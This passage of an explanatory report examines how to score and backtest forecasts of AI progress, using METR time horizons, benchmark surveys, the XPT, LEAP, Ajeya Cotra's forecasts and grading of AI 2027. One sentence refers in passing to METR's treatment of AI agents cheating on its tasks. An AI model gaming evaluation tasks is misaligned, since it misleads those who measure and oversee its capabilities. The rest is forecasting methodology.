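| Brier score | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Logarithmic score | −ln 0.3 = 1.20 | −ln 0.7 = 0.36 |

The second forecaster wins under both rules, but one event is weak evidence of skill. An observer who found the two equally credible beforehand should now give the second a 70% chance of having the better model. If 70% was the right probability, the forecaster who gave 30% would still have won three times in ten. Over 11 independent questions of this kind, the chance of that forecaster getting the better total score falls to 8%.

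The two rules differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98. After a forecast of 0.1%, it is 0.998, only slightly worse. The logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score therefore better exposes a timeline model that treats a possible outcome as impossible, but a single surprise can dominate the total.

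For a quantity such as a time horizon, forecasters can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

> CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*

*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be *x* or less, *y* is the value that occurred, and **1**{*x* ≥ *y*} equals 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The formula computes a Brier score for whether the quantity will be *x* or less, then adds up the scores over every possible *x*. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error.

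### A worked backtest

METR's January 2026 table lists 50% horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released the first on 24 February 2025 and the second on 24 November 2025, 273 days later. If horizons double every *d* days, the forecast for Opus 4.5 is 60 × 2^(273/*d*) minutes.

| Doubling time | Forecast | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 60 minutes | 2.4 too low |
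| 207 days | 150 minutes | 1.1 too low |
| 122 days | 283 minutes | 0.2 too low |
| 91 days | 480 minutes | 0.6 too high |

An error of one doubling means the forecast was wrong by a factor of two. The 122-day rate comes closest, and both slower and faster rates are much less accurate. A doubling time of 113 days would have given exactly 320 minutes.

The slower rate was METR's main published result. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025) gives it as 212 days. A later version of METR's paper gives 207 days, but the change adds only about three minutes to the forecast.

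Faster rates had also been reported well before November. In April 2025, comments on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* noted that horizons had doubled every 3.5 months over the previous year. The comments also included a guess that horizons would keep doubling every three to four months on well-defined tasks, but that performance on realistic ones would double every seven months. *Jolting hypothesis confirmed* (2025) quotes a METR analysis from that July in which the median doubling time across nine other benchmarks was about four months.

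But a forecaster who chose 122 days would have had to set aside other evidence. The nine benchmarks had doubling times between 2.5 and 17 months. Using only models released in 2024, Kwa and colleagues got about three months, the rate in the table's last row, but they did not consider it robust enough to extrapolate. They also had low confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven frontier models.

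Which forecast scores best also depends on the starting model and the version of the data. The next table shows results for the test repeated with OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, as the starting model and with METR's original task suite.

| Start | Task suite | Forecast at 207 days | Forecast at 122 days | Measured | Closer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Version 1.1 | 150 min | 283 min | 320 min | 122 days |
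| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original | 140 min | 264 min | 289 min | 122 days |
| o3 | Version 1.1 | 254 min | 427 min | 320 min | 207 days |
| o3 | Original | 198 min | 332 min | 289 min | 122 days |

When the forecast starts from o3, the slower growth rate scores better on the new tasks and the faster rate scores better on the old ones. The forecaster's growth assumption is the same in each column, but METR's estimate for o3 rose from 94 to 121 minutes, and its estimate for Opus 4.5 also changed.

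Each forecast needs a spread before it can be scored with the CRPS. Suppose a forecaster again starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes and uses a normal distribution over the number of doublings. A standard deviation of half a doubling puts about two-thirds of the probability within a factor of 1.4 of the central forecast, and a standard deviation of one doubling puts the same share within a factor of two.

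| | Single number | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 2.41 | 2.13 | 1.86 |
| 207 days | 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 122 days | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Adding uncertainty improves the slow forecast's score because that forecast was far off. The fast forecast's score improves with a little added uncertainty but worsens with a lot, because the CRPS also rewards precision.

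The spread matters even more for deciding which rate to believe. With a standard deviation of half a doubling, the measured value was about ten times as probable under the 122-day rate as under the slower one, so someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the faster one 91%. With a standard deviation of one doubling, it was only 1.8 times as probable, and the faster rate gets 64%. METR's confidence intervals imply measurement errors of roughly half a doubling for each model. These errors partly cancel because both models faced the same tasks, but individual models also scatter around any trend, and we can't estimate that scatter from one pair of models. Later models help, but they were measured on the same tasks, so the test also needs series based on other tasks.

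### Published backtests

Researchers have tested methods for predicting benchmark scores more often than they have tested whole timeline models. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) related scores on BIG-Bench to training compute. He adjusted the compute figures for models trained on more data than is most efficient, so that models with the same loss had the same figure. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that he could predict the average score from compute, but not the scores on individual tasks.

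Averaging probably explains some of the difference. If forecasts for 25 tasks have independent errors of about 20 points each, the error in their average is about 4 points. This is a reason to forecast an index rather than a single test, but a milestone that depends on one skill remains hard to predict.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of similar size, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The simplest methods predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The others first predicted a general measure of capability, either Elo or PC-1, then converted it into a benchmark score. Elo is a rating based on which of two chatbots' answers people prefer. PC-1 is the single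 number that best summarises the differences between models across several benchmarks.

The table gives the root mean square error for the best models, in percentage points. This measure of typical error gives large misses extra weight.

| Step in between | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute in methods with an intermediate step, perhaps because release date also reflects improvements in algorithms. But with few frontier models to test, small differences between methods may be luck. Some test periods lasted only two months, which provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. The comparison scored only central estimates, so it could not show whether the methods' uncertainty was realistic.

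In February 2025, the same researchers used the route from release date through Elo to make forecasts for January 2026. They chose it over the more accurate PC-1 because most leading models had public Elo ratings. Their low forecasts assumed a simple agent, and their high ones assumed the best agent software available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple agent and 62% with the best public one.

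| Benchmark | Simple agent | Best agent software |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.73 | – |

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about six points above the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models in January 2026. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because most of their data predated reasoning models. The error was smaller than the method's average error in the backtest, although the backtest covered different benchmarks and shorter periods.

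OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, cast doubt on the benchmark. The researchers had predicted that the best agents would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. A model might now pass 90% partly by remembering the expected solutions, in which case the forecast would be correct for the wrong reason.

The forecasts for simple agents are harder to score. They apply to one agent with a limit of 50 messages and two million tokens per task, so someone would have to run that agent with models from January 2026. For RE-Bench, the interval for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide is likely to contain the actual date, so only a score that also rewards precision can distinguish it from a more useful forecast.

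Kwa and colleagues instead tested whether their trend held for earlier models. They began with nine models from 2023 and 2024, which suggested that horizons doubled about every six months. The error bars were very wide, so they added the very short SWAA tasks, on which they could measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They finished writing these tasks before they saw any AI attempts, so they could not choose tasks that fitted the trend. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was 207 days, compared with 172 days for later models on the longer tasks, and the difference was within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the trend was not an accident of two years' data, but it does not test whether the trend will last.

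Held-out data can also improve the measurements that forecasts start from. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* compared ways of calculating METR's horizons by hiding a fifth of the data at a time and scoring the predictions with several proper scoring rules. A version that gives every AI the same slope beat METR's original method on all but one of 12 measures. Letting task difficulty rise unevenly with the time humans take improved the predictions further. These calculations don't use release dates, so the test can show which method measures horizons best but not which growth rate will continue.

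The same analysis shows a problem with scoring errors in doublings. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who expected fast growth would therefore score better in a backtest that begins with GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes, partly because the next few doublings were easy. The worked example starts at 60 minutes, so it excludes this stretch.

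### How backtests mislead

Anyone who builds a forecasting model in 2026 knows that reasoning models arrived in 2024 and that horizons then grew faster. Even if they leave the later data out of the fit, this knowledge can still influence their choice of curve, start date or parameters. The 122-day rate in the worked example has this problem, since its good result is one reason to use it as an illustration.

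Trying many models makes hindsight bias worse. Suppose a researcher tests 20 models that have no real skill, and each has a 10% chance of beating the baseline by luck. The chance that at least one does so is 88%, so researchers should report how many models they tried, including those they dropped. Requiring a model to beat the baseline from each of three independent cut-off dates lowers that chance to 2%.

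Revised data can also bring information from after the cut-off into a backtest. METR's move to version 1.1 of its tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A backtest with a cut-off in autumn 2025 should use the older numbers, even if the newer ones are better. Old results may be impossible to reconstruct because companies withdraw models.

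The cut-off in the worked example needs care. METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, so nobody could have used its trend on the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A May cut-off would solve this, but o3's result was public by then, and a sensible forecaster would have started from o3 instead.

The best models may also have no exact score. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits METR's trend to models from before coding agents became widely useful and compares it with later models. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, as METR does when fitting its own trend. In a backtest, this rule removes the results that most favour a forecast of fast growth. It is better to score the probability that each forecaster gave to a horizon of at least 16 hours, which doesn't require knowing the exact horizon. For April 2026, METR's fastest trend predicted about 16 hours and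 its slowest about 9. If each forecast has a standard deviation of one doubling, the probability of at least 16 hours is 50% under the fast forecast and 20% under the slow one. METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview then gives a Brier score of 0.25 for the fast forecast and 0.64 for the slow one.

Backtests also tend to contain less evidence than the number of questions suggests. If one new training method raises scores on 20 benchmarks, a forecaster who missed it will be wrong 20 times for the same reason. When every pair of *n* forecast errors has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent ones:

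> effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent questions. Adding benchmarks hardly helps, since even an unlimited number at that correlation would be equivalent to only two independent questions.

More cut-off dates help only if the periods being predicted don't overlap much. Three-year forecasts made a month apart share 35 of their 36 months. METR's series begins with GPT-2 in 2019, so by the end of 2026 it contains seven separate one-year periods but only two separate three-year ones. Forecasters can learn something from these data about errors in one-year forecasts, but very little about errors in three-year forecasts, and most timeline models forecast at least three years ahead.

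### Models of research automation

These problems are worst for models in which AI speeds up its own development. In his METR note, Kwa called a backtest of his model "likely not feasible", because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

His equations imply that there would have been little to detect. In the model, automating a share *f* of research tasks multiplies the pace of software progress by (1 / (1 − *f*))^*α*. If *α* is 0.2, automating 5% of tasks makes progress only 1% faster, and automating 37.5%, the middle of his range for January 2026, makes it 10% faster. At 90% automation, the gain is 58%. A model with this feedback and one without it would therefore have made nearly the same predictions for 2023 and 2024, so both could pass a backtest on those years even though their predictions for the 2030s could be decades apart.

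Extra parameters make it easier for a forecasting model to fit past data without predicting new data well. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, but METR's January 2026 trend includes only 11 record-setting AI systems, so no backtest on time horizons could check all 33.

Forecasters can still test parts of such a model, such as whether its past predictions of compute growth were right and whether effective compute predicts time horizons for models outside the fitted data. Testing the feedback itself requires forecasts made from now on. A forecaster could freeze the model today and use it to predict, for example, how often OpenAI's agents will succeed at four-to-eight-hour research tasks a year later, and how fast Anthropic's models will improve. If automation rises as predicted but progress doesn't speed up, the model has the wrong returns to labour, or something else has slowed research.

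### What tests of AI forecasters offer

Benchmarks for AI systems that make forecasts have had to solve several of the same problems. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) prevents leaks by including only questions about events that have not yet happened. Every two weeks, the benchmark draws 1,000 questions from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and public data, and teams have 24 hours to submit their language models' forecasts. Questions based on data cover up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

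In the first comparison, in 2024, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. The model still beat the superforecasters on 31% of the questions. A short test could easily have ranked the model above them, and most backtests of timeline models are short.

Timeline models could adopt some of these rules directly. Developers would have to submit a forecast for every question by the same deadline, so they could not skip the hard ones. ForecastBench fills in missing answers with a neutral forecast, which is 50% for questions based on data. Asking about the same quantity at several dates would also be useful, because a model may predict next year's time horizons well but show them accelerating too early after that.

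Half of the 1,000 questions concern pairs of events. Forecasters give a probability for each combination, such as both happening or only the first. For timeline models, such questions could test the link between capability and its effects. One question could pair METR's 80% horizon passing 40 hours by the end of 2027 with OpenAI's agents succeeding at more than 80% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks by then. Someone who thinks benchmarks predict real work would put most of the probability on both or neither happening, while someone who shares Naam's doubts would give more to the first happening alone. Scoring the two events separately would miss much of this disagreement.

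Other rules would transfer less well. While a market question is open, ForecastBench scores forecasts provisionally by their distance from the crowd's latest forecast. This works when crowds become more accurate as the question nears resolution. For a milestone decades away, it would mainly reward agreement with current opinion.

The benchmark now adjusts scores for question difficulty, as Epoch AI explains. On this scale, 100% is perfect and an uninformed guess gets 50%. Timeline models need a similar adjustment when they cover different years, since steady growth is easier to predict than a period when a new training method arrives.

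Other benchmarks avoid the wait for answers by using questions that have already been resolved. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) contains hundreds of these questions and provides an offline archive of tens of thousands of web pages for each one. Language models can research a question as if it were still open, without finding the answer online. The results suggest that this gives scores comparable to those from live questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines an archive with a live web search that screens out later information. Its software can generate questions for any past date, and the first release contains 287. All eight models tested had better Brier scores when they had access to research material.

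For timeline models, a similar archive would contain every version of METR's results, the ECI and published compute estimates, each with its release date. Everyone could then run a backtest from the same cut-off using the same figures, with later revisions excluded.

People who use the archive still remember what happened after the cut-off. To avoid this, researchers could give the archive to a language model whose training data end before the cut-off and have it choose the start date, curve and uncertainty. This would test the choices that people find hardest to make without hindsight, although the result would also depend on the language model's judgement. The most capable language models have the most recent training data, so they can be tested this way only on the last few months before the present. People who build timeline models can avoid hindsight more simply by publishing their code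 and full distributions now and letting others score them later.

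## How past forecasts of AI progress have scored

Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress for specific dates, and many of those dates have passed. Most of the forecasts are people's judgements, not the output of timeline models. Few of those that can be scored were made more than three years ahead.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems, MMLU, a test of recognising actions in videos, and a test of classifying images altered to cause errors.

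| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% in 2021, and the forecasters expected it to reach about 52% in 2025. Progress was three years ahead of that forecast. The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt also paid the Samotsvety team about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit, and the team gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

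The size of the miss also depended on a coincidence. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model whose developers published the result on the day the question closed. If they had published it a day later, the best score at closing would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have overestimated progress.

The next round went better. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares several forecasts for June 2023, including his own. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had warned in advance that their median of 72.5% was below the 74.2% he thought developers could reach by combining the strengths of two existing models. His published reasoning had correctly listed most of the sources of improvement on MATH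 but overlooked that developers would train larger models on more data. With only two questions, though, a good result could easily be luck.

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months, writing out their reasons and trying to persuade one another. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned what AI systems could do:

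| Outcome | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, their joint probability would be about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on the same improvement in language models, so the evidence is closer to that from a single question, which favours the experts by a factor of two to four.

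Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected more technical progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

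Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

### A survey about 2025

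In an AI Digest survey around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not typical of AI researchers. Epoch AI reviewed the results. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
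|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

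On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts were off by an average of 10 points, compared with 30 for a prediction of no change. The forecasts were therefore informative, although on SWE-bench Verified they were only two points closer than a prediction of no change.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25%, up from the previous record of 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low and those made after it were slightly too high, so the combined median fell between them. Among the benchmarks, the Cybench forecast was the furthest off. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test because such scores might attract scrutiny.

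The benchmark intervals contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, but this is limited evidence of excellent calibration. Everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome, so the nearly 700 intervals amount to five related tests.

Revenue was almost twice the forecast. About half of this error, measured in doublings, may have come from an outdated starting figure. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion included a number for OpenAI from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same 3.4-fold growth to the correct figure, they would have predicted about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

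Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. These questions partly test how cautious OpenAI would be, since a company may raise a rating because it cannot rule out a danger.

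### Forecasts for 2026 that quickly looked too low

In late 2025, the LEAP panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems would get five or more right about one time in 20, and developers tested several models, which made a lucky high score more likely. The result is therefore good evidence that the experts' forecast was too low, but not that progress was five years ahead of it.

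The second result concerns METR's 80% time horizon, for which the record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, 3.1 hours, passed the public's median. The other two medians would be correct only if the record rose by less than half an hour in the remaining seven months.

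The experts had in effect extended the old trend, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December requires a doubling about every seven months. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Eight hours is only 1.2 doublings beyond 3.4 hours, so the two forecasts imply that each doubling would take at least 29 months after 2026. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown or they did not check one answer against the other. Superforecasters gave 2028 for the eight-hour horizon.

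Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey about 2025, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case growth had sped up. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that she no longer thought agents were likely to fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours.

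Cotra's new figure is close to what METR's fastest trend predicts. METR published that trend two weeks after her original forecast, and extending it from Opus 4.5 gives about 120 hours at the end of 2026. But under METR's usual treatment of cheating, its estimates had not passed 24 hours by June. Cotra abandoned her original forecast because she thought it was wrong, but METR's tasks had become too easy to confirm that.

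She had also estimated the chance that AI would be able to do each of ten particular tasks by the end of the year, giving five a probability of about 80% and five about 20%. If those probabilities were right, AI should be able to do about five of the tasks by then. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her mid-August assessment, which she prepared with help from two AI models. AI had beaten a Pokémon game, solved every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and probably made a simple visual novel. It had also produced mathematics that she thought was good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not a publishable paper. Nobody had documented AI organising a child's birthday party without help, and it was clearly far from organising a wedding.

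Cotra estimated that these milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She did not automatically raise her probability that AI research would be automated, because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI.

### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* makes enough numerical predictions to be graded. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means events are on the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, the scenario's leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario came out. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months. Dividing two by six gives a pace of about a third.

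| Measure | Scenario | Reality by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| 80% time horizon | Corrected model's curve | Pace of 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon | Curve in the published graph | Pace of 0.66 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule, except perhaps the largest training run |
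| Uplift in AI research | Rising through the year | Well behind |

The group estimated that progress overall was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. It sorted the 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Taken individually, the predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considers less informative than capability. This is reasonable, but it affects when the scenario's takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, would begin. The scenario puts that 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace it would begin in December 2027, and at 84% in May 2027. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the start to mid-2028.

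In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and estimated that AI progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65%. Some of the rise may be due to a change in which predictions were graded. The group dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, and with them the poor result on SWE-bench Verified. It also dropped its computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been accurate, and began to grade uplift inside companies separately from uplift available to the public. Removing old predictions was reasonable because they are weak evidence of current speed, but the rise does not by itself show that AI progress sped up during 2026.

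The scenario's largest quantitative error in August was predicting much too large a rise in public attention to AI on the chosen survey. The scenario also has China concentrating its AI companies' resources in a single national project by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. The group thought the leading American companies had weaker security than the scenario described. The scenario puts China's best models about six months behind, but the ECI suggested a gap of about four months.

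The grading of uplift shows a weakness of the method. After METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed developers down, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI had helped at the start of the scenario. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for the start, so the grading showed almost no progress against the scenario, even though AI had become considerably more helpful during the year. The AI Futures Project said on its blog that this part of the grading was arguably too harsh.

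### Whether authors can grade themselves

The authors chose which predictions to count, how to measure them and how to combine them. This leaves a lot of room for bias, especially in the qualitative predictions. The authors judged most of these to be on schedule, but readers objected that some were too vague to be proved wrong. For instance, the scenario predicts that companies will update models "frequently", which could mean every few months or every day. Another reader noticed that the authors had marked several statements about the scenario's AI system Agent-1 as mostly correct, although the scenario's graph seemed to give Agent-1 a time horizon of between a week and a month, far beyond any real model at the time.

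The numerical grades are easier to check because the authors published a spreadsheet with every prediction and outcome. The grades don't look lenient. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by an outsider, found progress only about a month behind the scenario in the autumn of 2025. A reader who had reviewed the scenario in November said he would have put the pace of progress at 75% to 80% of the scenario's, higher than the authors did.

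Outside graders still have to use judgement. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another influential scenario, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. The grader found three predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. He stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, and the AI 2027 team could do the same.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades its own one-year forecasts. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The forecasts didn't include probabilities, so readers can't tell whether being right 48% of the time is a good record. That depends on how likely the events seemed when the forecasts were made.

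### METR's exponential and the faster curve

After the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, titotal wrote that METR's exponential had held up for nearly a year, while AI 2027's faster-than-exponential growth had not. The table is a rough check of that claim against later data. It starts each curve at 15 minutes in March 2025, as the AI 2027 forecast did, and leaves out any speed-up from AI's help with research.

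| 80% time horizon | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, doubling every 7 months | 54 minutes | 2 hours |
| AI 2027's exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 1.9 hours | 6.3 hours |
| AI 2027's faster curve, each doubling 10% shorter | 2.4 hours | 16 hours |
| METR's measurement (Mythos Preview) | 3.1 hours | – |

Mythos Preview was above all three curves and closest to the fastest. METR's long-run rate, which titotal thought had held up, was too slow by a factor of more than three. But an exponential that doubled every 3.6 months would have matched the measurement exactly, so one point is not enough to establish that the doubling time was shrinking. METR had also changed its tasks since 2025, and Mythos may have been an unusually large step.

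The criticism applies more strongly to the scenario itself, which assumes faster progress than the forecasters' central estimates. The original model puts the 80% horizon at about 120 hours (three work-weeks) by the end of 2026 on a path that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. Reaching that level from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours would have required the horizon to double about every seven weeks. Even METR's fastest trend for 50% horizons has a doubling time of almost 13 weeks.

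### Where forecasters tend to go wrong

Forecasters have underestimated test scores more often than overestimated them, and the largest errors were nearly all underestimates. The main exception is SWE-bench Verified, where the forecasts in AI 2027 and the survey about 2025 were both too high. This may be because the best score was already about 72% when the forecasts were made, which left little room for a surprising rise. Faulty problems in the benchmark may also have made the last points harder to gain. MATH, Cybench and OSWorld all started at 35% or less, where an S-shaped curve can soon become steep.

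Outside benchmarks, forecasters overestimated public concern about AI and OpenAI's valuation, and expected too much from climate technology. But revenue grew faster than even a group of unusually optimistic forecasters expected. These errors might mean that forecasters understand tests better than the world's response to technology. A slow response could also explain the overestimates, but not the revenue growth.

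AI experts did better than superforecasters on AI questions in the XPT, but this may not last. In LEAP, experts still tend to predict more progress when the two groups disagree, but in 2026 the superforecasters predicted faster progress on time horizons. The effort put into a forecast also matters. After the first year of his contest, Steinhardt thought, partly from informal conversations, that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters. A year later, experts who had given formal probabilities looked better than the superforecasters.

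Extending a trend is hard to beat, but forecasters still have to choose which trend to extend. LEAP's experts and Cotra both stayed close to the long-run growth of time horizons in 2026, and both would have been more accurate using the trend since 2024. That trend could also mislead later forecasters if growth slows.

### What a good year implies about a distant date

In the survey about 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but Epoch AI found them no more accurate. They averaged −0.014 for accuracy, compared with 0.059 for the rest, where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a difference at least this large would appear by chance 39% of the time.

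The outcome therefore gave neither group more credibility, but it does not show that their dates are equally plausible. About 90% of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, so most of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s, and the survey tested few people who expect it after 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, while Eli Lifland expects AGI much sooner. Epoch AI thinks an important difference between them is how much they infer about human-level AI from benchmark progress, so accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle their disagreement.

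The XPT compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than inaccurate ones. However, 38 questions are too few to measure skill well, and the noise in the scores weakens the measured correlation. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as about 0.2. The result also can't show whether accurate forecasters will be right about the long run, because those outcomes aren't known yet.

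Short-run accuracy is more useful when the quantity is an input to the model that produces the date. Cotra's biological anchors report is an example. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, reviewed the report's predictions in a retrospective that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. He found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing power, but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when they improved by about 200%. After five years, the first rate makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient and the second 243 times. A forecaster who knows about this error can correct the input and recalculate the date without judging whether Cotra is a good forecaster in general.

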